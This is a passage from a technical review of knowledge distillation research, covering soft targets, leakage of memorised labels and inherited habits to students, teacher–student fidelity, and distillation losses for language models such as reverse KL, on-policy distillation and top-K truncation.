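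Temperature may explain part of the disagreement. In the CIFAR-100 experiments by Zhou and colleagues, the student of a smoothed teacher trailed the student of an unsmoothed one by 0.2 points at $T = 2$, 0.3 at $T = 4$ and 0.6 at $T = 6$. A higher temperature makes the ratios between wrong answers count for more, so losing them should hurt the student more. Dataset size might also matter, because a teacher that can't fit all its training images may keep some of the differences between them. None of these studies tested either explanation directly.

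Zhou and colleagues give a different account, based on bias and variance. Bias is the error that would remain after averaging over many training runs, and variance is the error from differences between runs. They rewrite the distillation loss as the loss on the true label plus a correction. The true-label loss reduces bias by pushing the correct logit up, and the correction reduces variance by pushing it down. At $T = 1$, the correction outweighs the true-label loss whenever the student assigns the correct answer a higher probability than the teacher does. They call images where this happens "regularization samples".

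At $T = 4$, about 17,700 of the 50,000 training images were regularisation samples with an ordinary teacher, and about 24,800 with a smoothed one. The researchers then applied the distillation loss to only some of the images.

| Images with the distillation loss | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 73.3% |
| Regularisation samples only | 73.9% |
| All others | 74.6% |
| All | 74.9% |

Most of the gain therefore remained when the teacher did not hinder the student in this way. The split isn't a clean test of similarity, because it did not separate the wrong-class probabilities from the rest of the target in either group. The claim about variance is also partly an assumption, because Zhou and colleagues inferred from earlier work that distillation reduces variance and did not measure it.

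If distillation were only a form of label smoothing, it should always make a student's predictions more spread out. *Knowledge Distillation ≈ Label Smoothing* (2023) tested this on four classification tasks and found that distillation can make them less spread out. The experiments used a single random seed, but one clear counterexample is enough to reject the claim that distillation is only label smoothing. Softness may still provide part of the benefit, as the results with shuffled and artificial targets suggest.

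### Soft targets compared with top answers

Most of these experiments compare soft targets with true labels. On CIFAR-100, the true labels are almost the same as the teacher's top answers, because a well-trained teacher gets nearly all of its training images right. The gains of 1 to 4 points in the tables above therefore also roughly estimate how much a student would lose by receiving only the teacher's top answers for those images.

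The gap is much smaller when the teacher labels many new images. In *Weighted Distillation with Unlabeled Examples* (2022), a ResNet-50 teacher trained on 5% or 10% of ImageNet's labels and then labelled more than a million other images for a ResNet-18 student.

| Labelled share of ImageNet | Teacher | Student, soft targets | Student, top answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36.7% | 38.44% | 38.42% |
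| 10% | 51.9% | 53.43% | 53.18% |

These are averages over ten runs, with a margin of less than 0.1 points, so the difference in the second row is probably real but small. The top answers are themselves useful here because the student has no true labels for most of the images.

In *One Student Knows All Experts Know*, Xue, He and colleagues (2022) found a similar gap on ImageNet, with 75.7% for soft targets and 75.4% for top answers. Their teacher was a mixture of experts, a network that sends each input to a few of its many sub-networks. The student started from weights merged from those sub-networks and also trained on the true labels, so it had less to learn from the teacher's outputs than a student starting from scratch.

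Touvron and colleagues tested image transformers of three sizes, and at every size students given the teacher's top answers beat students given its soft targets, by 1.1 to 2.1 points. But the students given soft targets scored exactly the same as students with no teacher at all three sizes, which fits the low weight that the soft targets had in the loss.

Top answers also take much less space to store. With 1,000 classes, a top answer takes about ten bits, while a full distribution at 16 bits per probability takes 16,000. *A Dataset is Worth 1 MB* (2026) uses top answers for this reason. It sends a remote device only the labels for images the device already has.

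Soft targets have a clearer advantage when the training set is small. *Pool-Select-Refine for Allocation-Aware Generative Dataset Distillation* (2026) trained students on small sets of synthetic images, and soft labels matched or beat hard ones at every size. *Rethinking Dataset Distillation* (Dey, Sahdev and colleagues, 2026) compared carefully chosen images with random ones in reduced training sets. The chosen images consistently did better with hard labels, as earlier work had found, but had no convincing advantage with soft labels. The teacher's probabilities apparently made up for most of what a random selection lacked.

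## Memorised facts and incidental habits that soft targets pass on

The experiments so far mostly measured how much soft targets improve a student's accuracy. Soft targets can also make a student resemble its teacher in ways that have little to do with accuracy. A student can learn labels that its teacher memorised and that never appeared in the transfer set, or learn to ignore colour because its teacher does. This is possible because every soft target precisely measures the function the teacher computes, and enough measurements can determine the whole function.

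### Recovering a linear teacher

Take a teacher that answers yes or no to inputs made of three numbers. It multiplies the numbers by the weights 1, −2 and 0.5, adds the results to get a logit $z$, and gives "yes" a probability of $1/(1+e^{-z})$. A student has the same form but doesn't know the weights, and its transfer set contains three inputs:

| Input | Teacher's logit | Soft target (probability of "yes") | Hard label |
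|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.731 | yes |
| (0, 1, 0) | −2 | 0.119 | no |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.622 | yes |

Since $z = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, the three soft targets determine the three weights exactly, while the hard labels determine only the weights' signs. A student with weights of 1, −1 and 1 fits all three hard labels, but for the input (1, 1, 0.5) its logit is 0.5, so its answer is "yes". The teacher's logit for the same input is −0.75, so the teacher's answer is "no".

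*Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation* (Phuong and Lampert, 2019) proves a general version of this. If each input has $d$ numbers and the student trains by gradient descent from weights of zero, its weights converge to the teacher's once the transfer set has $d$ inputs, as long as none is a linear combination of the others. (If the teacher also adds a constant to its logit, the student needs one more input.) With fewer inputs, the student learns the projection of the teacher's weights onto the space the inputs span. From the first two rows of the table, it would learn weights of 1, −2 and 0.

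They also show that adding a soft target never increases the angle between the student's weights and the teacher's, whereas adding a hard label can. If there is a clear gap between the two classes, the expected share of inputs on which student and teacher disagree shrinks exponentially with the size of the transfer set, even while the set has fewer than $d$ examples. The usual guarantees for hard labels give almost no information with so few examples.

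Hard labels can reveal much more if someone chooses the inputs carefully. The logit is exactly zero on the boundary between "yes" and "no", so a boundary point gives an equation, where an ordinary hard label gives only an inequality. It's easy to find such a point by moving from a "yes" input towards a "no" input until the answer changes. For the teacher above, (1, 0.5, 0) and (1, 0, −2) are both on the boundary, so the second weight is −2 times the first and the third is half the first. These ratios, with one ordinary label to fix the sign, are enough to copy every answer but not the probabilities, because weights of 2, −4 and 1 give the same answers with more extreme probabilities.

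People who try to steal models use both approaches. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) copies logistic models by solving equations built from their confidence values. *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes an earlier attack that uses boundary points to recover a network's last layer well enough to match the original perfectly. Ordinary distillation doesn't search for boundary points, so a student trained on hard labels has only the inequalities to learn from.

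*Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) shows that the function a deep ReLU network computes often determines its weights, apart from changes that don't affect any output, such as reordering the neurons in a layer. In principle, then, a network's outputs can reveal nearly everything about it, including what it has memorised.

### Memorised labels that the student never saw

Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, tested whether memorised facts pass to students this way. They assigned random labels to random points, so there was no rule to learn and the teacher could only memorise. They trained the student on some of the points and tested it on the rest. The teacher had memorised every label, so its top answers matched the assigned labels. Anything the student learned about the unseen points therefore had to come from the rest of the teacher's output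 distribution.

In the simplest experiment, the points lay on a plane and had three possible labels, and students trained on 60% of the points. Students trained with hard labels got about 30% of the unseen points right, which is roughly chance, while those trained with soft targets got about 50%. With 20 possible labels, hard labels gave 6% and soft targets 66%. To fit every label, the teacher has to bend its boundaries around individual points, which also changes its probabilities at nearby points.

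For a linear teacher with two classes, it is possible to work out when the student recovers everything. Let $n$ be the number of points the teacher memorises, $d$ the number of coordinates per point, and $\rho$ the share of the points that the student sees. Two conditions matter:

$$\frac{n}{d} \le 2 \quad \text{(the teacher can memorise all the labels)}, \qquad \frac{n}{d} \ge \frac{1}{\rho} \quad \text{(the student can identify the teacher)}$$

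The limit of 2 comes from Cover's theorem, a classic result for large $d$. The other condition is that the student needs at least $d$ soft targets, as in the theorem by Phuong and Lampert. Both conditions can hold only if the student sees more than half of the points. With 1,600 coordinates and $\rho = 0.8$, they hold when the teacher memorises between 2,000 and 3,200 points. If it memorises 2,400, the student sees 1,920 of them and can solve for all 1,600 weights, so it should also get the other 480 right. In the experiments, the two thresholds were 1.96 and 1.26, close to the predicted 2 and 1.25.

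Below the identification threshold, students still did better than chance, probably because learning the label of a point the student never saw shifted the teacher's weights in that point's direction, and part of that shift remained in the projection that the student learned. More classes make full recovery easier. In experiments with up to 50 classes, the number of soft targets needed to identify the teacher stayed about the same, but the number of labels the teacher could memorise grew.

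Behrens and Zdeborová also used a task with a rule, adding two whole numbers and taking the remainder after division by 113. The teacher, a small transformer, trained on 3,830 of the 12,769 possible pairs. Such models first memorise their training pairs and learn the rule only much later, so the researchers could stop training some teachers early, when these teachers had mostly memorised their pairs.

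At a temperature of 10, students of these teachers recovered all the memorised pairs they had not seen, if they trained on a large enough share of the rest. On pairs the teacher had not seen either, they did no better than the teacher. They had copied what the teacher had memorised without learning to add, although they trained five times as long. At a temperature of 0.1, the soft targets were nearly hard labels and the teacher no longer mattered. Students with enough pairs then learned the addition rule themselves and outperformed the teacher.

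Soft targets from a memorising teacher therefore kept students from finding the rule. When the teacher had already learned to add, a high temperature helped, and the students learned the rule almost immediately and from fewer pairs.

In networks with one hidden layer, students seem to have two ways of learning from a memorising teacher. They can memorise the soft targets one by one, which somewhat improves their accuracy on unseen points, or they can reproduce the teacher's whole function. When the teacher had memorised 100,000 points, students trained on a moderate share of them could do neither, and failed to fit even their own training points. With a larger share, accuracy jumped to 100% on both seen and unseen points.

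The researchers also ran a version of the missing-3 test on these networks. When they removed every training point of one class but kept that class's probabilities in the remaining soft targets, the student still recognised most unseen points of the class. When they kept the points but deleted the probabilities, the student did badly on the class. Because the labels here are random, no class resembles any other, so the student can't have relied on similarity between classes. The original result with handwritten digits may therefore not be due to similarity alone.

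Small probabilities mattered more here than they did for photographs. When the student would otherwise have matched the teacher, setting only the smallest of the 100 probabilities in each target to zero did serious damage. (At the temperature of 20 used in this test, even the smallest probability may have been well above zero, in which case the change also gave the student false information.) Training on only a teacher's top few probabilities, a common way to save space, might therefore remove much of this leakage.

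The largest test used GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The teacher learned to assign 6,000 sequences of three random numbers to 1,000 random classes, and students with the same architecture trained on its soft targets for some of those sequences.

| Share of sequences the student saw | Accuracy on the unseen sequences |
|---|---|
| 20% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 52.4% |
| 80% | 65.2% |
| Chance | 0.1% |

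No GPT-2 student recovered everything, but even the one with 20% of the list did about 200 times better than chance. An earlier workshop paper, *Knowledge Distillation for Random Data* (Behrens, 2025), reports the same kind of leakage with real-world data whose labels had been randomised. The leakage also occurred when students trained on similarities between the teacher's internal representations instead of its logits.

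### Memorised text in language models

These teachers did little but memorise, and their students usually had the same architecture. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) studied a more ordinary case. They fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter teacher on a million passages of web text and distilled it into a 1.4-billion-parameter student. They counted a passage as memorised if a model, given the first 50 tokens, reproduced the next 50 exactly.

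| Model | Passages memorised | Passages shared only with the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.33% | |
| Small model, ordinary fine-tuning | 0.17% | |
| Student, soft targets | 0.07% | 18 |
| Student, hard labels | 0.07% | 50 |

The last column counts passages that the student and the teacher had memorised but the ordinary small model had not. The teacher had memorised 1,955 passages that the ordinary model had not, and the soft-target student inherited fewer than 1% of them. Nearly everything the student memorised was easy, repetitive text that the other two models had also memorised.

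The hard-label student inherited 2.7 times as many of these passages, though the difference was only 32 passages out of a million. The hard labels here were text written by the teacher, which continued the start of every passage by always choosing its most probable token. Whenever the teacher had memorised a passage, its continuation copied the original, so the student trained directly on the memorised words. In the random-label experiments, "hard label" meant something different and the student never received the memorised labels in any form, so the two results need not conflict.

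Despite the low rate of inheritance, the student may have learned something about the other passages, because the test required it to reproduce 50 tokens in a row. A student whose top answer was right 95% of the time, independently for each token, would complete only about 8% of passages without a mistake. The student was also much smaller than its teacher. Borkar and colleagues suggest that ordinary training forces a small model to give high probability to text it can't really predict, whereas a student that can't match its teacher's certainty can learn a flatter distribution.

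They also distilled the same teacher again after removing the 706 passages that the soft-target student had memorised. The new student memorised only four passages. Because the teacher had memorised most of the 706, this is fairly close to testing whether a student can pick up passages it never saw. The result suggests that long passages rarely leak through soft targets on other text.

Raising the temperature increased the leakage of random labels in one study but reduced the memorisation of text in the other. This makes sense if the information about unseen items is in the small probabilities, which a high temperature emphasises, while verbatim recall depends on giving one token a high probability at each step.

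Revealing that an example was in the teacher's training data takes much less information than reproducing it. In *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023) describe a photograph of a red parrot that was in the training sets of some teachers but not others. From the predictions on ten other images in the student's training set, they could tell with 73% accuracy whether the teacher had trained on the parrot. Only two of the ten images were of birds. The other eight had similar red hues, and teachers trained on the parrot gave them soft targets with slightly more probability on birds.

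On average, distillation made it harder to identify the teacher's training examples, but it gave some examples almost no protection. Higher temperatures increased the risk, as they did for random labels.

### Habits that students inherit

A student can also pick up broader habits than the parrot photograph's small effect on other red images. *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* trained a ResNet-50 teacher on ImageNet with randomly altered colours, which taught it to give the same answer whatever an image's colours. The paper then distilled the teacher into a ResNet-18 that saw only the normal colours, and measured how often each network gave the same answer for an image and a recoloured copy.

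| Network | Same answer after recolouring |
|---|---|
| Teacher | 92.5% |
| ResNet-18 without a teacher | 71.3% |
| ResNet-18 with the teacher's soft targets | 82.1% |

The student closed about half of the gap without training on a recoloured image, possibly because photographs of the same thing already vary in colour. If a teacher that ignores colour gives a red car and a blue car similar soft targets, a student that relies on colour will have a higher loss on at least one of them.

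Two controls support the view that this habit came from the teacher. Students scored considerably lower when their teacher was trained without altered colours. Soft labels made without a teacher, from the true labels and random noise, raised the student's score only slightly.

Students also became more vulnerable to images manipulated to fool their teachers. Tiny changes to a photograph can make a particular network misclassify it. Images that fooled a ResNet-50 teacher also fooled a ResNet-18 trained without a teacher 44.2% of the time, and a distilled ResNet-18 48% to 52% of the time, depending on the distillation method. The effect was larger in one teacher-student pairing on CIFAR-100, where soft targets raised the rate from 31.2% to 48.6%. Images designed to fool an unrelated network did not fool distilled students noticeably more often than other students, so the distilled students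 had acquired their own teacher's weaknesses rather than becoming easier to fool in general.

This happened even when distillation didn't improve accuracy. With one choice of settings, the distilled ResNet-18 was slightly less accurate than the one trained without a teacher (69.2% versus 70.0%), but images manipulated to fool the teacher still fooled it more often. Someone who measured only accuracy would have concluded that this student learned nothing from its teacher.

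A teacher that relied on shapes more than textures passed some of this preference on to its student. Students also improved on types of image that only the teacher had seen. In one test, the teacher trained on photographs from four collections and the student on three of them. On the fourth, the student's accuracy was 71.8% with soft targets and 54.3% without a teacher.

Some inherited habits are harmful. The researchers trained a student network to classify faces by gender, using data chosen so that it did about equally well for people of every race. They then distilled knowledge into it from a teacher that was more accurate overall but did relatively badly on one group. The student's average accuracy rose, but it improved less on that group, even though its own training data was balanced.

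Habits passed much less easily between different kinds of network. When the teacher was a transformer and the student a convolutional network, the student's preference for shapes hardly changed, and images manipulated to fool the teacher fooled the student no more often than they fooled a network trained without a teacher. Insensitivity to colour did pass on, but less strongly.

### Students that don't match their teachers

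Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) found in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* that students usually don't end up as close copies of their teachers, which is surprising if soft targets can reveal a whole teacher. They measured fidelity, which is how closely a student's predictions match its teacher's, mainly by how often the two give the same top answer.

For a small network on MNIST, fidelity exceeded 99% once the transfer set was large enough. On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-56 trained on the outputs of an ensemble of five ResNet-56s agreed with that ensemble on at most 86% of test images, even after the researchers tried many ways of varying the training images. Students of a different ensemble often agreed with the first ensemble nearly as much. Most of the agreement therefore arises because any two good classifiers will often both be right, not because the student copied its teacher.

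Fidelity was low even when teacher and student had the same architecture, so the cause wasn't that the students were too small. A lack of data wasn't the main cause either, since a ResNet-20 student matched the top answers of a teacher with the same architecture on only 79% of the images it trained on. Training for 5,000 passes through the data, more than ten times the usual number, raised this to only 83.3%.

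The main obstacle was optimisation. A student with the teacher's weights would match it perfectly, so the researchers started students from a blend of those weights and random ones. With up to 25% of the teacher's weights, training got stuck at a poor solution. With 37.5%, agreement was close to 100%. Starting from the teacher's untrained weights did not help, with 77.1% agreement on test images compared with 77.2% from a random start.

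Low fidelity doesn't always reduce accuracy, since a student can only outperform its teacher by disagreeing with it. When the student and teacher had the same architecture, enlarging the transfer set made the student a closer copy but less accurate. With an ensemble of three networks as the teacher, closer copies were slightly more accurate.

Later studies also give mixed results on whether students that match their teacher more closely perform better. On small image datasets, *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that students with higher fidelity gained more from distillation, although none matched its teacher fully. For language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that distillation made students' responses more like the teacher's than ordinary fine-tuning did, but that this similarity was only weakly related to student performance.

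Studies that find low fidelity measure something different from studies that find inherited habits and leaked labels, which helps explain why their results seem to conflict. A teacher's influence is hard to detect from agreement on ordinary test images, because students often agree with the teacher on these even without distillation. In *What Knowledge Gets Distilled*, a student trained without a teacher agreed with the ImageNet teacher on at least 75% of normal test photographs, and distillation barely changed this. The effect of distillation was clearest on images unlike any that the student had trained on. Without distillation, the student agreed with the teacher on at most 40% of sketches and on 12% of images reduced to their edges, and some distillation methods raised agreement on the edge images to 30% or more.

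A student can also acquire a teacher's habit without matching the teacher's probabilities. Suppose a student of the linear teacher above stops training early, with weights of 0.8, −1.5 and 0.2. Its probabilities for the three inputs are 0.690, 0.182 and 0.550, none of which matches the teacher's. But its logit for (1, 1, 0.5) is −0.6, so it answers "no", as the teacher does. The student trained on hard labels got this input wrong.

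Real students' errors in matching their teachers also follow a pattern. *On student-teacher deviations in distillation* (Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues, 2023) compared the two models' confidence in the teacher's top answer on each example, and found that students tended to exaggerate the teacher's high or low confidence. On images where the teacher had low confidence, students often had even less. In many language tasks, students were even more confident than the teacher where the teacher was already confident. This happened even when the two models had the same architecture. Such a student's probabilities can differ quite a lot from its teacher's even if both models have high or low confidence on the same examples.

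Nagarajan and colleagues trace the exaggeration to gradient descent, which learns the strongest patterns in the data first. They prove for linear regression that a student relies on those patterns even more than its teacher, and they find the same tendency in small neural networks. This would also help explain how a student can outperform a teacher with the same architecture, since the weaker patterns it neglects are more likely to be noise.

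Recovering a teacher's function exactly is much harder than inheriting part of it. Exact recovery requires a suitable architecture, enough soft targets and a training process that finds the matching solution. Training finds that solution easily for a linear student, because the loss has no poor solutions to get stuck in, but it may not for a deep network. The GPT-2 students of Behrens and Zdeborová never reproduced their teacher's function exactly, but the best one still correctly predicted 65.2% of the random labels that it had never seen.

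## Full distributions, samples and top answers in language models

Behrens and Zdeborová used GPT-2 to sort sequences into 1,000 classes. In ordinary use, a language model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary at each position in a text. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes*, put current vocabularies at 128,000 to 262,000 tokens. The soft target at each position is the whole distribution, given the tokens so far, so a 500-token answer has 500 soft targets.

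Storing a teacher's full distributions takes a lot of space. In *Sparse Logit Sampling*, Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues (2025) estimate that soft targets for a trillion tokens would fill 128 petabytes with Llama 3's vocabulary. That is about 128,000 bytes per token, compared with 17 bits for the token itself. Developers therefore often train students on less information, usually text that the teacher wrote or the teacher's few most probable tokens at each position.

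### Why samples average out to the soft target

Suppose a text begins "She put the cup on the", and the teacher gives "table" a probability of 0.6, "desk" 0.399 and "cloud" 0.001. (Ignore all other tokens.) Draw a token $Y$ from this distribution $p$, and let $e_Y$ be the hard label with 1 for the drawn token and 0 for the others. The average label over many draws is

$$\mathbb{E}[e_Y] = \sum_y p_y\, e_y = p$$

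With a student distribution $q$, the gradient on the student's logits is $q - e_Y$ for a sampled label and $q - p$ for the soft target. Since the average of $e_Y$ is $p$,

$$\mathbb{E}[q - e_Y] = q - p$$

For a given context, the gradient on each of the student's weights is a linear function of the gradient on its logits, so the two methods have the same average effect on every weight.

Top answers don't have this property, because the label here is always "table".

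Samples are noisier than soft targets, however. In 10,000 draws, a token with a probability of 0.01 usually appears between 80 and 120 times, close to the expected 100. A token with a probability of one in a million has only a 1% chance of appearing at all, and if it does, its share of the draws is at least 100 times too high. Samples therefore show the likely alternatives fairly well but give almost no information about how the teacher ranks very unlikely tokens.

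The equality also requires the same contexts. If the teacher writes a whole text $y$ by sampling at a temperature of 1, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P}\big[-\ln Q(y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim P}\Big[\sum_t H(p_t, q_t)\Big]$$

where $P$ and $Q$ are the teacher's and student's distributions over whole texts, and $p_t$ and $q_t$ are their next-token distributions at position $t$. Training on the teacher's text is thus equivalent, on average, to training on its soft targets for that text. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, an article from October 2025, makes the same point. If the teacher samples at a lower temperature, or never picks its less probable tokens, the text represents a sharper distribution than the teacher's own.

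After the first few tokens, the same context rarely comes up twice, so the student usually gets one draw from each distribution and has to combine draws from similar contexts. Thinking Machines Lab found that the noise from sampling can harm the student. They fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on text it had sampled itself. The teacher and student start out identical, so soft targets would give a gradient of exactly zero. With samples, the gradient is zero only on average, and each batch moves the weights slightly. The model became worse at following instructions at every practical learning rate.

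### Top answers for whole sentences

A top answer can also be a whole sentence, as in the method Kim and Rush introduced for machine translation in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (2016). Their teacher translated every training sentence by beam search, which keeps several promising partial translations at each step and ends with one that has a high total probability. The student then trained on these translations as if they were the true ones. *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Non-autoregressive Machine Translation* (2019) describes this method as the zero-temperature limit of ordinary distillation over whole sentences.

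For comparison, they trained other students on human translations and the teacher's soft target for each token. The scores below are for English-to-German translation and use BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token.

| Student with 84 million parameters | BLEU, greedy decoding | BLEU, beam search | Average probability of its greedy translation |
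|---|---|---|---|
| Human translations only | 14.7 | 17.6 | 0.9% |
| With soft targets for each token | 15.4 | 17.7 | 1.0% |
| Teacher's beam-search translations | 18.9 | 19.0 | 16.9% |

The teacher scored 17.7 with greedy decoding and 19.5 with beam search. The last student did well without learning the teacher's distribution. The teacher gave its own greedy translation an average probability of only 1.3%, while this student gave its own about 13 times that. The student was also much worse at predicting human translations. Kim and Rush suggest that it saved capacity by modelling only the most probable translations.

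The comparison changes both the text and the kind of target, but another of their experiments keeps the text the same and adds soft targets to the teacher's translations. With beam search, this lowered the score of the student in the table by 0.1 points but raised the scores of a smaller English–German student by 0.7 and a Thai–English one by 0.8, so the distribution still helped the two smaller students when they already trained on the teacher's best translations. With greedy decoding, both German scores fell by 0.2 and the Thai score rose by 0.9.

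### Forward and reverse KL

With full distributions, the developer can choose between forward and reverse KL divergence. Both average the log ratio of the two models' probabilities, but forward KL averages over the teacher's distribution and reverse KL over the student's. The choice makes a large difference for tokens to which the teacher gives almost no probability, such as "cloud".

| | table | desk | cloud | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
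|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.6 | 0.399 | 0.001 | | |
| Broad student | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.218 | 0.883 |
| Narrow student | 0.95 | 0.049 | 0.001 | 0.561 | 0.334 |

Forward KL favours the broad student, which covers both good answers but would produce "cloud" a fifth of the time. Reverse KL favours the narrow student, which avoids that mistake but gives "desk" almost no probability.

For the broad student, the gradient on the "cloud" logit is 0.20 with forward KL and 0.88 with reverse KL. If the teacher lowered the probability of "cloud" to one in a million and gave the difference to "desk", the forward gradient would stay at 0.20 but the reverse gradient would rise to 1.99. The reverse KL gradient therefore depends much more on very small teacher probabilities, as long as the student gives the token a noticeable probability.

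Reverse KL does little to raise the probability of good tokens that the student considers very unlikely. If a student gave "desk" a probability of one in a million, forward KL would raise its logit with a gradient of about −0.4, but the gradient from reverse KL would be only about −0.00001. Before using reverse KL, Thinking Machines Lab trained its students on ordinary text so that they would already give the teacher's tokens some probability.

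In *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation*, Zucchet and Linderman (2026) show that forward KL leaves a student with a predictable amount of extra uncertainty. Once training has converged, multiplying the student's last-layer weights by a number slightly above or below 1 no longer changes the average loss. Averaged over contexts, this means that

$$\sum_i (q_i - p_i)\, z_i = 0$$

where $z_i$ are the student's logits. The average logit is then the same under both distributions, so the student's cross-entropy with the teacher equals its own entropy. Since cross-entropy is the teacher's entropy plus the KL divergence,

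$$\bar H(q) = \bar H(p) + \overline{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$$

where the bars are averages over the training contexts. A student that can't match its teacher thus ends up more uncertain than the teacher, by exactly the divergence that remains. The same holds for ordinary pretraining if we treat the source of the text as the teacher. Zucchet and Linderman found that the entropy of several OLMo 2 language models closely matched their loss on the data they had last trained on.

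This is consistent with the earlier finding that students trained on the teacher's top answers become overconfident. A top answer is a target with no entropy, so the student's entropy falls as its loss falls, however uncertain the teacher was.

Reverse KL has no such guarantee. In most of the simulations, it made the student less uncertain than its teacher, but it made the student more uncertain when the teacher was too hard to imitate.

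### When the student writes the text

When a student trained only on text it did not generate makes a mistake, it has to continue from a context unlike its training data, which can lead to more mistakes. If each token has a 1% chance of taking the output outside the kind of text the student was trained on, only 13% of 200-token outputs will stay within it.

On-policy distillation deals with this by having the student write the text while the teacher supplies a distribution for each position. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) developed the method in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, using T5 models with 77 million to 800 million parameters as students of a 3-billion-parameter teacher. Compared with older distillation methods, the students' gains were 2.1 times as large on summarisation, 1.7 times as large on translation and 1.9 times as large on arithmetic. The best divergence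 depended on the task. Reverse KL did much better than forward KL for following instructions, but it made summaries less varied.

Thinking Machines Lab used a version that needs only the teacher's probability for each token $x$ that the student wrote. The loss estimate is $\ln q_x - \ln p_x$. For the broad student above, this is −0.18 for "table", −0.29 for "desk" and 5.30 for "cloud". The average of these values, weighted by the student's probabilities, is 0.883, which is the reverse KL.

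This also estimates a full-distribution loss from samples, but the samples come from the student. If "cloud" appears in a fifth of the student's samples, training soon uses the teacher's probability for "cloud", even if that probability is so small that the word might never appear in text sampled from the teacher.

Qwen3's developers reported large gains from on-policy distillation in 2025. According to figures Thinking Machines Lab reproduces, a model trained on teachers' outputs solved 55.0% of the problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning raised its score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation instead raised it to 74.4% in 1,800.

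In the lab's experiment, a model trained on 400,000 teacher-written answers scored 60%. On-policy distillation raised its score to 70% with about 77,000 more prompts. The lab extrapolated that reaching 70% with teacher-written text alone would take about 2 million prompts in total. These comparisons show the combined benefit of probabilities from the teacher and text from the student, but not how much each contributes.

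Zucchet and Linderman tested separately how the training text and the divergence affect the student's entropy. They distilled Qwen3 models into a student with 0.6 billion parameters, using forward or reverse KL on text written by either the teacher or the student. Forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it, regardless of which model wrote the text. Using text written by the student also raised entropy slightly, but this effect was only a third to a half as large as that of the divergence. The low entropy often seen after on-policy distillation therefore seems to come from reverse KL, although each condition had only one run.

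### Keeping only the top K tokens

To keep more than one token per position, but not all 128,000, developers often take the teacher's $K$ most probable tokens. This seems harmless because a few tokens usually have nearly all the probability. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* reports that in successful on-policy runs, a small set of tokens shared by teacher and student had 97% to 99% of the probability.

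But the missing probability has to go somewhere. Let $m$ be the teacher's total probability for the tokens it keeps. If the student has to match these probabilities with zero as the target for everything else, the gradient on each kept token is, as Anshumann and colleagues show,

$$m\,q_i - p_i$$

which is zero when $q_i = p_i/m$. If the top tokens cover 80% of the probability, a student that matches its target gives 0.5 to a token for which the teacher gave 0.4, and nothing to any token outside the top $K$. The bias is the same at every visit to a context, so it doesn't average out as sampling noise does.

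Anshumann and colleagues instead propose drawing tokens at random from the teacher's distribution, many times per position, and using each token's share of the draws as its target. These targets are unbiased, for the reason given above. They compared the methods using an 8-billion-parameter teacher and a 3-billion-parameter student trained on 100 billion tokens.

| Target at each position | Loss on text | Calibration error | Average score on language tasks |
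|---|---|---|---|
| True next token | 2.37 | 0.3% | 55.6 |
| Top 12 tokens | 2.50 | 4.7% | 56.6 |
| Top 50 tokens | 2.40 | 1.8% | 57.1 |
| About 12 different sampled tokens | 2.35 | 0.2% | 57.5 |
| Full distribution | 2.34 | 0.2% | 57.5 |

Training on about a dozen sampled tokens worked nearly as well as training on the full distribution. In a smaller model, the gradient from 12 sampled tokens was within 4 degrees of the full gradient. The angle was 58 degrees for the top 12 tokens and 30 degrees for the top 300. The top-$K$ students predicted text worse than a student trained without a teacher but did better on the tasks, so the bias from keeping only the top tokens distorted their probabilities more than it hurt their answers.

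Adding one extra "token" for everything outside the top $K$ partly fixes this. With 50 tokens and a 300-million-parameter student, it lowered the loss from 2.80 to 2.77 and nearly eliminated the calibration error, but the full distribution reached 2.75. Spreading the missing probability evenly over the vocabulary gave 2.85, which was worse than ignoring it. This resembles the results for image classifiers, where soft targets were not enough if they didn't rank the wrong answers correctly.

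Many developers instead rescale both models' top-$K$ probabilities to add up to 1. This removes the pressure to give other tokens zero probability, but also any pressure to keep their total low. Khanbayov and Kurban give an example with 12 tokens, in which the teacher and student agree exactly and the top four tokens have 80% of the probability. Lowering all four of the student's top logits by $\ln 6$ doesn't change the ratios among these tokens, so the loss is still zero, but the other eight tokens' share of the probability rises from 20% to 60%.

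This drift also appeared in practice. A student trained on the top 256 tokens gave 7.8% of its probability to other tokens, compared with 4.7% for a student trained on full distributions and 2.2% for the teacher. Adding the usual loss on true tokens made the gap about four times smaller. Overall, the drift mattered less than which teacher and student were paired.

On-policy training can make the problem worse, because a student that picks improbable tokens creates contexts in which the teacher is less reliable. Huang and Wei (2026), in *Tail-Aware Top-k On-Policy Distillation*, trained three students on mathematics with the top 16 tokens. In one run, accuracy fell from above 70% to below 20% as the probability outside the top 16 rose from near zero to about 70%. This drift appeared when the teacher was much stronger than the student and $K$ was about 64 or less. They fixed the drift with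 the same kind of extra token.

| Student | One token, sampled by the student | Top 16, rescaled | Top 16 plus an extra token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.2% | 33.4% | 38.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.6% | 10.6% | 18.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 44.3% | 42.2% | 44.6% |

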